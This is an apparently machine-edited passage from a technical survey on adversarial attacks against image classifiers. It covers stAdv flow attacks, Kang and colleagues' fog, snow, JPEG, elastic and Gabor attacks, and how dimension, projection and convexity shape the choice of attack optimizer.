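The stAdv attack, introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), moves each pixel independently. It gives every pixel in the new image a flow vector pointing to the place in the original where it gets its colour. Flows in Wasserstein attacks instead move brightness between pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and so 2,048 flow values. Grid search is impossible because testing every combination of just five settings per value would take over 10^1,400 queries.

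The attack can use gradients because it interpolates between pixels. If a pixel takes its value from a point 0.3 of the way from a neighbour with value 0.2 to one with value 0.8, it gets 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Moving that point towards the second neighbour raises the value by 0.6 per pixel, the difference between the two neighbours. In an area of uniform colour the rate is zero, so the attack works mainly at edges and in textured areas.

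The attack minimizes a margin-type loss for a chosen target class plus 0.05 times a roughness penalty. The penalty adds up the differences between the flow vectors of neighbouring pixels. Because the attack sets no fixed limit, Xiao and colleagues could use L-BFGS with a line search and no projection. Shifting the whole image adds nothing to the penalty because every pixel moves equally.

On undefended networks, stAdv succeeded on at least 99.95% of MNIST attempts and 98.8% of CIFAR-10 attempts. Another optimizer could hardly improve on these rates, and they don't measure robust accuracy because the attack has no fixed limit. Later flow attacks use other optimizers. *SSTA* (2023) uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, and *STBA* (2024) estimates gradients from queries to attack black-box models.

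Gradients seem to work better here than on rotations because the attack can move in far more directions. A local maximum among rotations may no longer be one if each pixel can also move by itself. Engstrom and colleagues similarly suggest that having so few parameters makes the many local maxima harder to escape.

### Fog, snow and other unforeseen attacks

Kang and colleagues built a set of attacks to test whether defences withstand kinds of change they were not trained on. Besides the L1 attack described earlier, it contains five that alter an image indirectly:

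| Attack | What the optimizer adjusts |
|---|---|
| JPEG | The frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses to describe small patches |
| Elastic | A field of flow vectors, which the attack then blurs |
| Fog | The numbers behind a standard algorithm for drawing random fog |
| Snow | The brightness and direction of snowflakes at random positions |
| Gabor | The orientation, bandwidth and other features of striped noise |

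All five attacks are differentiable, so they can follow gradients back to these quantities. Searching over these quantities often replaces a complicated set of allowed images with a simple set of allowed numbers. The JPEG attack runs PGD with an L-infinity limit on the coefficients, although the resulting images don't form an L-infinity ball. The elastic attack limits each flow vector separately and smooths the flow by blurring it instead of adding a penalty. Blurring only averages the vectors, so no pixel moves further than the limit.

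For evaluation, each attack takes 200 steps towards a random wrong class. For the JPEG and elastic attacks, the step size is the limit divided by the square root of the number of steps. The fog, snow and Gabor attacks use a fixed scale, because their parameters have the same range at every strength. In adversarial training, ten steps were enough for most attacks, but the elastic attack needed 30 because it was harder to optimize.

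Kang and colleagues scored each network's accuracy over six strengths of an attack, relative to networks trained against that attack. Raising the L-infinity limit in training from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the score against L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average score over the six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. An evaluator who tested only L-infinity attacks, even with a better optimizer, would have missed this decline. But the experiments don't compare optimizers for the unforeseen attacks, so each score may overestimate robustness.

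### Dimension, projection and convexity

The number of free parameters matters most in choosing how to optimize an attack. Although rotations and shifts form a small convex box with a trivial projection, PGD did worse on them than ten random guesses. An evaluator can search the whole set when there are only three parameters, but gradients are the practical choice for a white-box attack with thousands. How to use them depends on the shape of the set.

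PyGRANSO's small gains over APGD suggest that there is little reason to replace PGD when projection is exact and fast. If projection is slow or inexact, a change of variables may fix this, as with JPEG coefficients or with transport plans under a Wasserstein limit. If no such change is available, as with LPIPS, a penalty or a constrained solver is the better choice, and the evaluator has to check that each final image is within the limit.

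Convexity matters mainly for Frank-Wolfe, which stays inside the set only if the set is convex. The L1.5 and L8 balls are convex, but the LPIPS set may not be. The linear minimization oracle of a Frank-Wolfe attack has a simple formula for both balls, which Liang and colleagues describe as beyond the reach of projection-based attacks. For L1.5, each pixel changes in proportion to the square of its slope, so slopes of 3 and −0.5 give changes of 0.997ε and −0.028ε. Keeping pixels in their valid range complicates this formula, but an attack built on it might match the constrained solver in much less time.
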